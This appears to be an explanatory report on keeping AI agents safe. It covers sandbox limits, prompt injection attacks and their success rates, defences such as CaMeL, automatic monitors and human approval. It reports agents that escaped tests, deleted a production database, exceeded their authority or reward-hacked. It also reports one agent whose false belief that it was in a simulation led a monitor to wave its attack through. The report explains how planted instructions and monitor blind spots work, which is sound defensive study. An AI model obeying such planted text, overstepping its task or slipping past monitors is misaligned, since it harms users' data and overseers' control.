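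Protection also weakens as the number of agents grows. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one did. In July, the agents also shared what they found. OpenAI is therefore adding tripwires, automated attacks by its own models on its defences, and tools to shut down an evaluation quickly.

High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a task needs it, and other research workloads can get live access case by case. Each exception will need the scrutiny that the package store did not get.

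### What tight limits cost

The main objection to these restrictions is that an agent with very little access is not much use. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability. An employee who must request access for each new website or folder may switch the sandbox off. Anthropic also argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, organizations lose out by not deploying them.

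Limits can disrupt an agent's work less if they depend on whether an action is reversible. The agent can then edit, test and make mistakes in a staging copy, and is stopped only before it does something that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 percent of a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 300 tool calls would include two or three irreversible ones on average, so stopping the agent at each of them would be far less disruptive than asking for approval 300 times.

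The 0.8 percent figure is a rough estimate. Claude classified individual tool calls without seeing whole sessions, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. An agent that mostly emails customers or makes payments would have a much higher rate.

It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an action is reversible. In April, deleting a Railway volume could be undone if it was done from the dashboard but took effect immediately through the API, and the agent at PocketOS did not check what its command would affect. It therefore works better to build the limit into the system that carries out the action than to rely on the agent's own assessment. Railway made API deletions reversible by adding a delay, and customers could still delete volumes. A company could similarly hold an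 agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them.

Leaks are the hardest case, because no delay or backup can undo them. An agent with read-only access can't delete customer records, but it can still copy them to an outside server if it has an open network connection. This is a reason for stricter limits on where an agent can send sensitive data, even when everything it does inside the company is easy to undo.

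## Can agents resist instructions hidden in what they read?

Restoring a backup can't undo a data leak, and an outsider can try to cause one just by emailing planted instructions to someone whose agent reads their inbox. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

### An email that asks for files

Suppose an employee asks an agent to sort the morning's email into folders and summarise anything urgent. The harness adds the new messages to the prompt, including one that looks like a delivery notice from a supplier. This email contains a request near the bottom, in text the employee would probably never see, for whoever is handling the mailbox to forward last month's invoices to an outside address.

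The model's next tool call depends on how it interprets the request. It files the notice under "deliveries" if it treats the request as part of a message to be sorted, but it searches for the invoices and sends them if it treats the request as a job to do. The harness carries out both the search and the sending because the employee gave the agent access to the mailbox. The summary may still be accurate, so the employee may notice nothing.

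The attacker only had to send an email and never had access to the mailbox. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim either, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one.

### Why the flaw is structural

Websites used to have a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language that databases use. A site might build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, so a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the name apart so that the database treats anything the visitor types only as a name.

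The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* why this remedy doesn't work for language models. A model receives its user's instructions and the text of an email as one sequence, and predicts what should come next. The harness marks where each part came from, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over an email's. But the model has only learned to respect this priority, and nothing enforces it the way a database enforces the separation of command and name. The model also couldn't summarise an email that had no influence on its output.

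Even with a perfect label on every sentence, the model would still have to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, because an agent that ignored every instruction it read would be of little use. If the employee says "do what Maria asks in her email", the instructions in the email are the task. Similarly, a coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a library's documentation.

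According to The Record, the NCSC prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority for them. The usual remedies for confused deputies don't work for language models.

### How attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. This is the same calculation behind an agent's 37 percent chance of finishing 100 steps without an error.

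Repeated attacks on an agent aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for an older model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have reached 38 percent within ten and more than 99 percent within 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep failing there. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help, but making 100 attempts instead of one still raised the attacker's chance of success more than thirteenfold.

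### Success rates in 2026

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on. The table gives results from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September. Both companies have since released newer models. A scenario counts as breached if at least one attempt succeeded.

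| Agent and type of work | Attempts per scenario | Could the attacker adapt? | Breached without injection safeguards | Breached with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 15 | No, fixed attacks | 1.0% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 15 | No, fixed attacks | not reported | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 200 | Yes, by training on the test scenarios | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
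| Fable 5.1, coding, newer attacker | 200 | Yes, with longer training | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer by its screen | 200 | Yes, by training on the test scenarios | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | 10 | No, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The mixed tasks come from a Gray Swan benchmark of about 1,800 attacks. People wrote the attacks in public competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against many models. A successful attack makes the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Fable 5.1's result is the best that Anthropic reports. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and the rates for most other developers' models were between 24 and 53 percent.

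This is the nearest thing to an independent comparison, but staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper describing the competition, *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), with staff of the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Astra is also rough, because the sets of attacks differ slightly and only Astra had its safeguards on, which should have favoured Astra. Fable 5.1's rate is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 attempts, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

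### How much depends on the attacker

The coding tests show that a low attack success rate may mean little if the attacker is weak. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then ran it on the latest models in the same scenarios. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same scenarios against Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning on and no injection safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts and the newer one in 90.93 percent.

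The newer attacker also reversed the ranking of the two models, so a buyer who relied on the older results would have chosen the less robust one. The older attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26 percent of attempts and against Opus 5 less often. The newer attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87 percent of attempts, well below its rate for Opus 5.

This also casts doubt on earlier perfect scores. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment had failed every time, even without safeguards. No later result shows how Opus 4.6 would do against the newer attacker, but several of its successors did badly against it.

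Anthropic calls the newer test "highly permissive" and doesn't treat its results as a forecast. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and 200 attempts may attract attention. This objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to it and practise on their own account before sending anything to a victim.

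Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have improved more clearly. VentureBeat reported attack success rates against Opus 4.6 in this setting of 17.8 percent on a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th, or 57.1 percent by the 200th with safeguards. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14 percent, and in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. However, Gray Swan built its stronger attacker for coding, and an equally strong one built for screens might succeed more often.

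### Training a model to resist

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps producing new injections. The models learn to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. In OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, the share of injections that worked fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra, an eighteenfold drop. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a model would probably do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

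Planted instructions can also come from other agents, as on the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July. OpenAI built a simulated board full of messages urging agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. It repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions.

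Training models to resist hidden instructions adds little burden for users at the time of use, which is its main attraction. But it doesn't guarantee that a model will resist them, and an overly cautious model may ignore instructions that its user did want it to follow.

### Filtering what goes in and out

Anthropic adds automatic checks, which it calls probes, that inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. They flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the email example, a probe would examine the delivery notice. Auto mode adds the classifier described earlier, which would examine the request to forward the invoices. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. As with two layers of network isolation, the benefit depends on whether they fail independently, and a request that looks like ordinary business might get past both.

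In the coding test with the newer attacker, probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent. However, the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. Probes therefore slow an attacker down but don't stop one who has 200 tries. They helped Sonnet 5 much less, cutting the rate from 19.47 to 15.76 percent.

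Auto mode did better in the browsing test, where none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the result amounts to 110 trials without a breach, which is compatible with a breach in up to about 3 percent of scenarios. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

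Every false positive from a filter interrupts legitimate work. Filters can also interfere with each other, and in Fable 5.1 one against misuse made the agent easier to hijack. This separate classifier detects requests related to hacking and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that the stronger model can't be misused. In the test with the newer attacker, about 64 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among these. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach.

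That zero may slightly overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the classifier had already removed the requests that most resembled hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### CaMeL: deciding before reading

Another approach accepts that a planted instruction may fool a model, and limits what a fooled model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

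Suppose the employee asks the agent to find the latest invoice from the printing firm and send it to the accountant.

1. A planning model sees the employee's request but none of the email. It writes a short program: search for messages from the printing firm, take the newest, extract the invoice, look up the accountant in the address book, and send.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires making sense of messy text, such as finding the invoice number in a message, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model. That model has no tools and can only return a value of the kind requested.
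3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from an email keeps the email's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that people have written in advance. A rule might allow invoices to go only to addresses from the company's own address book. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

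If one of the printing firm's emails contains an instruction to forward other files, only the reading model receives it, which can't forward anything. The planning model has already fixed the list of actions.

The labels are necessary because an attacker might change the details of an action without changing the action itself. Suppose the employee had said that the accountant's address was in the latest email. A planted instruction could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead, and the program would send the invoice there. The label would show that the address came from an email, so the rule would stop the call.

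CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style work for agents, with provable security. The undefended system completed 84 percent, so the agent lost about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. An earlier version of the paper reported 67 percent for CaMeL, so better engineering had already narrowed the gap.

The guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and someone has to write them. If they are too strict, the user will have to answer many questions. CaMeL also can't stop a message from misleading the model that reads it about facts, so a summary may be false even though no forbidden action takes place.

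The drawback is probably greater for work in which each step depends on what the agent has just read. The agent that repaired the invoice program didn't know which file to open until it saw the error message. A program written in advance can include some alternatives, but foreseeing them all is hard. A request such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email" fits the design even less well, because the user wants the untrusted text to determine the actions.

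### Three ingredients of a leak

Companies can apply a simpler version of the same idea without building a system like CaMeL. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can hide instructions in the content it reads and get it to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this.

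The email agent has all three, since it can read the company's mail, anyone can write to it, and it can forward messages. Forwarding is the easiest to remove. The employee asked only for sorting and a summary, so least privilege would have ruled it out anyway. Another agent might research suppliers on the open web with no access to the company's files. A third could analyse payroll data and send reports to head office, if it reads nothing from outside.

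Confirming that an ingredient is missing takes some care. A web request can carry data out as well as bring it in, so an agent that can't send email may still be able to leak data. Internal documents can also contain untrusted text, such as something a colleague pasted in from a customer.

The rule also covers only theft. An agent with no outside connection could still obey a planted instruction to delete files. Meta's version, the "Agents Rule of Two" from October 2025, addresses this by expanding the third ingredient to include any action that changes something. An agent may have two of the three ingredients, but a person should supervise any task that needs all three.

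Many of the most useful agents need all three. An assistant that answers customers' email has to read messages from strangers, look up their orders and write back. The Record mentions a proposed solution whose author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A company can still restrict each ingredient for an email assistant, for example by letting it see only the orders of the customer who wrote and reply only to that customer's address.

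### Whether anyone can solve it

The NCSC thinks there may never be a complete remedy for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. It calls the problem a residual risk that no product can remove, and wants organisations to manage it through how they design, build and operate their systems. In some cases that might mean not using a language model for the job.

The developers largely agree. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to web scams and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve it. Anthropic had written a month earlier that no browser agent was immune, and that even a 1 percent attack success rate left a meaningful risk. Their September system cards report large improvements, but neither company claims to have eliminated the problem.

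Attack success rates have fallen a long way in the year since these statements, but that doesn't answer NCSC's argument, which was about guarantees. Fable 5.1 resisted all but five of 7,124 attacks that had worked well on other models, which is probably better than most people manage with fraudulent email. But the jump from 2.68 to 90.93 percent for Opus 5 came from a better attacker alone, and developers can't know what the next attacker will find.

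CaMeL is the better counterexample because it does provide a guarantee, though one that comes from the software around the models and covers a narrower range of work. Companies can have firm protection now for tasks that fit such a design if they accept a few more failed tasks. Agents that must read strangers' text and decide from it what to do next have no comparable protection, so the safety of their users' data depends on how much the agent can access when an attack succeeds.

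## How much do automatic monitors catch?

An agent with narrow permissions can still misuse the access its task requires, and nobody may be watching during a long task. Developers therefore use automatic monitors to check what their agents do. The published error rates depend heavily on the test cases. Claude Code's auto mode missed about 6 percent of dangerous actions in one test and 81 percent in another.

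### What each kind of monitor reads

The earliest check is a classifier that reads the user's request, often along with the model's replies, and ends the session if the subject is off limits, such as breaking into computers. Developers build these classifiers mainly to keep users from harming other people. They offer little protection against an agent that oversteps during a harmless job, because a request like "fix the invoice program" doesn't look suspicious.

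A tool-call check, such as the one in auto mode, runs just before the harness carries out an action, so it can prevent harm.

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, which can reveal the purpose of an action that looks innocent. For example, an agent might use the same command to download a file it needs for the task or to look for the answer key inside. In an early OpenAI experiment, GPT-4o read the reasoning and actions of a more advanced model being trained on coding tasks, and was effective at spotting reward hacking. In later tests, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. The company judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

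Offline review covers whole sessions after they end, so it can find harm spread over several steps. If the invoice agent opens the customer list, compresses it and uploads a file, each step might look routine by itself. OpenAI added monitoring of entire sessions after its long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

Companies combine these methods, and a chain-of-thought monitor can run live or offline. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers that monitor the company's internal agents before people respond: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

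### One deletion in auto mode

Suppose the employee asks the agent to fix the invoice program and "tidy up afterwards". The agent finishes the repair, then asks to run a command that deletes a folder of old invoices from the company's shared drive. This example is invented, but it follows the procedure Anthropic describes for auto mode.

Users can write rules that let certain actions skip the classifier. Some users' rules would let almost any command through, so auto mode ignores those rules. The deletion matches no remaining rule and affects files outside the project folder, so it goes to the classifier.

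The classifier's fast first check is instructed to err on the side of blocking, so it flags the deletion. The slower second check determines what the command would do, even if the agent has wrapped it in a script, and compares the effect with more than twenty rules. The rules cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. A few actions are exempt, such as installing software that the project already lists.

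Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. It treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Tidy up afterwards" doesn't mention the shared drive, so the classifier blocks the deletion and instructs the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might then delete only the temporary files it created, or ask the employee what to do.

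The classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, because an attacker could plant instructions there, so it can't determine whether the folder holds final invoices or leftover test files. Anthropic accepted this limitation, but by August it had started giving the classifier some facts directly, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard work the user hasn't saved to version control.

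Codex's auto-review covers fewer actions because it skips anything the sandbox already allows. OpenAI says auto-review either blocks a risky action or asks the user.

### How often auto mode is wrong

The second, slower stage of auto mode's classifier reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent, because it cleared some actions that the first stage had caught.

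Anthropic calls 17 percent "the honest number". That is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It sometimes treated a phrase like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a forced update that overwrites the code's history, or treated an earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

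Later tests used more obvious dangers. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of these commands, far more than the testers did.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after seeing some of the attacks that got through, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

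besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* relays a much worse result from a stress test with 128 scenarios, which varied how many things an action would affect and how risky the surroundings were. Of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, auto mode let 115 through. Some of them never reached the classifier, since auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder, but it missed 70 percent even of those that did. It also blocked about 20 percent of the harmless actions. This is a second-hand account of a small test in which a Claude model did the grading, with people checking it, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

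| What auto mode had to catch | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the improvements | not reported | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in coding sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions by agents that overstepped | 52 | 17% |
| Actions beyond the agent's authority in the stress test | 142 | 81% |

Auto mode is good at catching actions that look like attacks and much worse at catching those that look like overzealous help. Overzealous help is probably the more common problem for an ordinary company, because its agents are usually doing a legitimate task when they go too far. Anthropic tells users to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

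The clearest public figures for Codex's auto-review come from a test commissioned by Anthropic, a competitor, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with auto-review, so auto-review stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards, which may do better. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on, but this is weak evidence for auto mode because only 0.09 percent succeeded without it.

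At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent making 300 tool calls would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one wrong block. This is usually a minor problem because the agent just tries another way. But if the agent reaches the limit on blocks when no user is available, the harness ends the session, so an overnight job could stop halfway.

### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, to see which would have caught them. None of these monitors had been active during the tests.

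| Monitor | Mythos 5, malicious package | Opus 4.7, real company | Research model, real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers on the request | Blocked at the start | Blocked at the start | Blocked at the start |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

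The cyber classifiers got a perfect score, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of words), before the agents had done anything, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have blocked an exercise that stayed within its limits just as quickly, so Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. When Anthropic had them score only the agents' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the agents reached the internet. The classifiers can evidently detect hacking, but these results don't show that they can distinguish an authorised target from an unauthorised one.

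Auto mode is meant to make that distinction, so its results are more informative. Denials end the session only when the agent gets three in a row or 20 in total. If each of a model's actions had the same independent chance of denial and the agent kept trying, auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 after about seven actions on average and Opus 4.7 after about eleven. The research model would typically have taken more than 200 actions before reaching a limit.

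Not all the agents keep trying after a block, though. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often attempted something similar and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack, so a single denial might have been enough to stop it. But at a denial rate of 7 percent, the first denial would come after about 14 actions on average, and the agent could already have done harm by then. Anthropic thinks the rate was so low because the session looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed not to block.

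The most worrying result is that the offline monitor, which uses Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

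This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that reading a model's reasoning helps. Reasoning is useful evidence when it openly states what the model is trying to do, but it is misleading when the model has convinced itself of a false excuse. In the research model's case, the reasoning revealed the attack. The transcript contained little other evidence of harm, so the monitor would probably have missed the incident without the model's remarks. A company that hid the reasoning from its monitor because of the Mythos 5 case could therefore miss an incident like the research model's.

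### Replaying the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the activity in July at several points. Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as dangerous, and auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

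OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring failed partly because, before the incident, it had focused on employees' use of coding agents and not on research tests. OpenAI has since extended it to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every setting in which a model has tools.

OpenAI attributes a hundredfold reduction in harmful actions to its products' standard instructions and harness. If the figure holds up, monitors would have far fewer harmful actions to catch, but they wouldn't catch a larger share of them.

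### What a replay can't show

A developer that tests a monitor on a known incident knows what the monitor should find and can, even unintentionally, write instructions that fit the case. Anthropic reports that its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them to detect this kind of behaviour. Auto mode and the cyber classifiers had a fairer test because Anthropic had built them for other purposes.

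Replaying only harmful sessions also can't measure a monitor's false positives. A monitor that flagged every session would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning has the same limitation unless readers know how many harmless sessions would have set off the same alert that week.

Three incidents are also very few, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that the monitor misses more than half of such incidents. If the results are independent, a monitor that catches 37 percent of them has about a 5 percent chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

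The known incidents may also be the easier ones to find. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and if others leave fewer traces, a search won't find them and so a replay won't include them.

Tests like Apollo's avoid some of these problems, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to attacks it hadn't seen. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents. But a simulated attack may differ from what a real agent would do. Anthropic considers Apollo's attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and doesn't treat the 7 percent miss rate as an estimate for ordinary use.

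Outside testers have also found gaps in both companies' internal monitoring. METR (2026) reported vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March, some of which have since been fixed. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood on July 21.

### Nine real alarms among 5,000 false ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. It flags nine harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,990), so only about one alarm in 560 is real.

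In general, if a fraction *p* of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a fraction *r* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. Improving the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 100 percent would raise the number of real alarms from nine to ten. To make half of all alarms real, the developer would need to cut the false positive rate from 0.5 percent to about one in 110,000.

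At five minutes per alarm, one person would need more than 400 hours to check all 5,000. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alarms, and could then let through the nine harmful actions the monitor flagged.

Developers usually deal with this by adding a second automatic check. If it keeps 90 percent of the real alarms and dismisses 99 percent of the false ones, people would have to review about 58 cases, eight of them real. Together, the two checks would miss two harmful actions instead of one. Auto mode's slower stage makes the same trade-off.

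In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. No team of people could have read that many in a few weeks, so the conclusion depends on Claude rarely missing an incident. The search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small number here too.

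False alarms are less of a problem for a tool-call check than for an offline monitor. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 wrong blocks, but in most cases the agent would try another approach and nobody would have to investigate. When an offline monitor raises an alarm, someone usually has to work out what happened. Developers therefore have a reason to set offline monitors to flag less, which also makes them miss more real problems.

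### When two monitors make the same mistake

A second monitor helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. In that case, if each monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions, only 1 percent will get past both.

Errors often have a common cause, though. Suppose one harmful action in eleven comes with a plausible excuse, and each of two monitors misses 90 percent of those but only 2 percent of the others. Each monitor misses 10 percent overall, but together they still miss 7.4 percent, because the second misses most of what the first misses. Adding the second monitor cuts misses by about a quarter, when the developer may have expected a tenfold reduction.

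The Mythos 5 incident is a real case of a shared error, in which the model's training and the offline monitor failed for the same reason. The model mistook its environment for a simulation. A monitor was supposed to be able to correct that mistake, but the offline monitor accepted the model's argument for it.

Anthropic designed auto mode to avoid this by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier. The classifier may still catch an action that breaks a rule when a model hides its intentions, but it may miss harmful intentions that appear only in the model's reasoning. The replays fit this fairly well. Auto mode denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, while the offline monitor flagged almost none. Auto mode denied only 7 percent of the research model's actions, but the offline monitor caught the model. That monitor depended on the model describing the harm, so its warning might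 have come too late.

Running the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also add false alarms. If each version wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of actions, the two together could produce up to 10,000 false alarms per million actions.

Even when the reasoning is hidden, auto mode's classifier and the offline monitor may misjudge some situations in the same way as the agents they check, because all of them run on Claude models. OpenAI recommends several independent controls at each stage, from preventing an attack to detecting it and limiting the damage. It also warns that capable agents may attack the monitoring itself, so companies have to protect their monitors as they would any other important system.

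### From an alert to a pause

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. In June, OpenAI received an alert about its agents' scanning and traced it to the hacking test, but staff let the test continue.

OpenAI has since set rules for the response. Its chain-of-thought monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff who can end the experiment at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

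OpenAI applies the rule only to the most severe alerts. There are hundreds of false alarms for each real one, so applying it to every alert would mean pausing research all the time. The initial severity rating is therefore very important. A system that rated the network scanning in June as minor would not have started the 30-minute clock.

Staff may also miss an alert. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has an entry dated November 9 for Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

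If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a dangerous agent could keep acting for about an hour after the monitor first detects it. That response would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access, but far too slow at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database in nine seconds. A monitor helps against damage that fast only if it checks the command before the harness runs it.

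## Does human approval make agents safer?

A person can also check each command before the harness runs it, and Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. In Anthropic's test of this role, people stopped 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands. That is a poor result for one form of human oversight, but other forms give the person different tasks.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

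The employee with the broken invoice program could approve each of the agent's commands, watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, or leave it alone and check the repaired program at the end.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | How fast they must act |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | What this command would change, and whether the task calls for it | No deadline, but the agent waits for every answer |
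| Watches and can interrupt | What the agent is doing now, and what it should be doing | Before a harmful action finishes, which may be a matter of seconds |
| Reviews the result | What a correct result looks like, including requirements that no test covers | Before anyone relies on the result, which is too late for a leak or a payment |

Much oversight happens before an agent asks for approval. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers also set limits in advance and worked out a plan with the agent.

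In every arrangement, the person needs the power to act on what they see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a company give someone the authority to stop or narrow an action before it holds them accountable for it. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue, so information and authority may not be enough.

### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93 percent. It attributes the high approval rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

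A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that reviewers approve commands without reading them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of commands. To find out whether reviewers are reading, an evaluator has to plant a command they should refuse.

Anthropic planted commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

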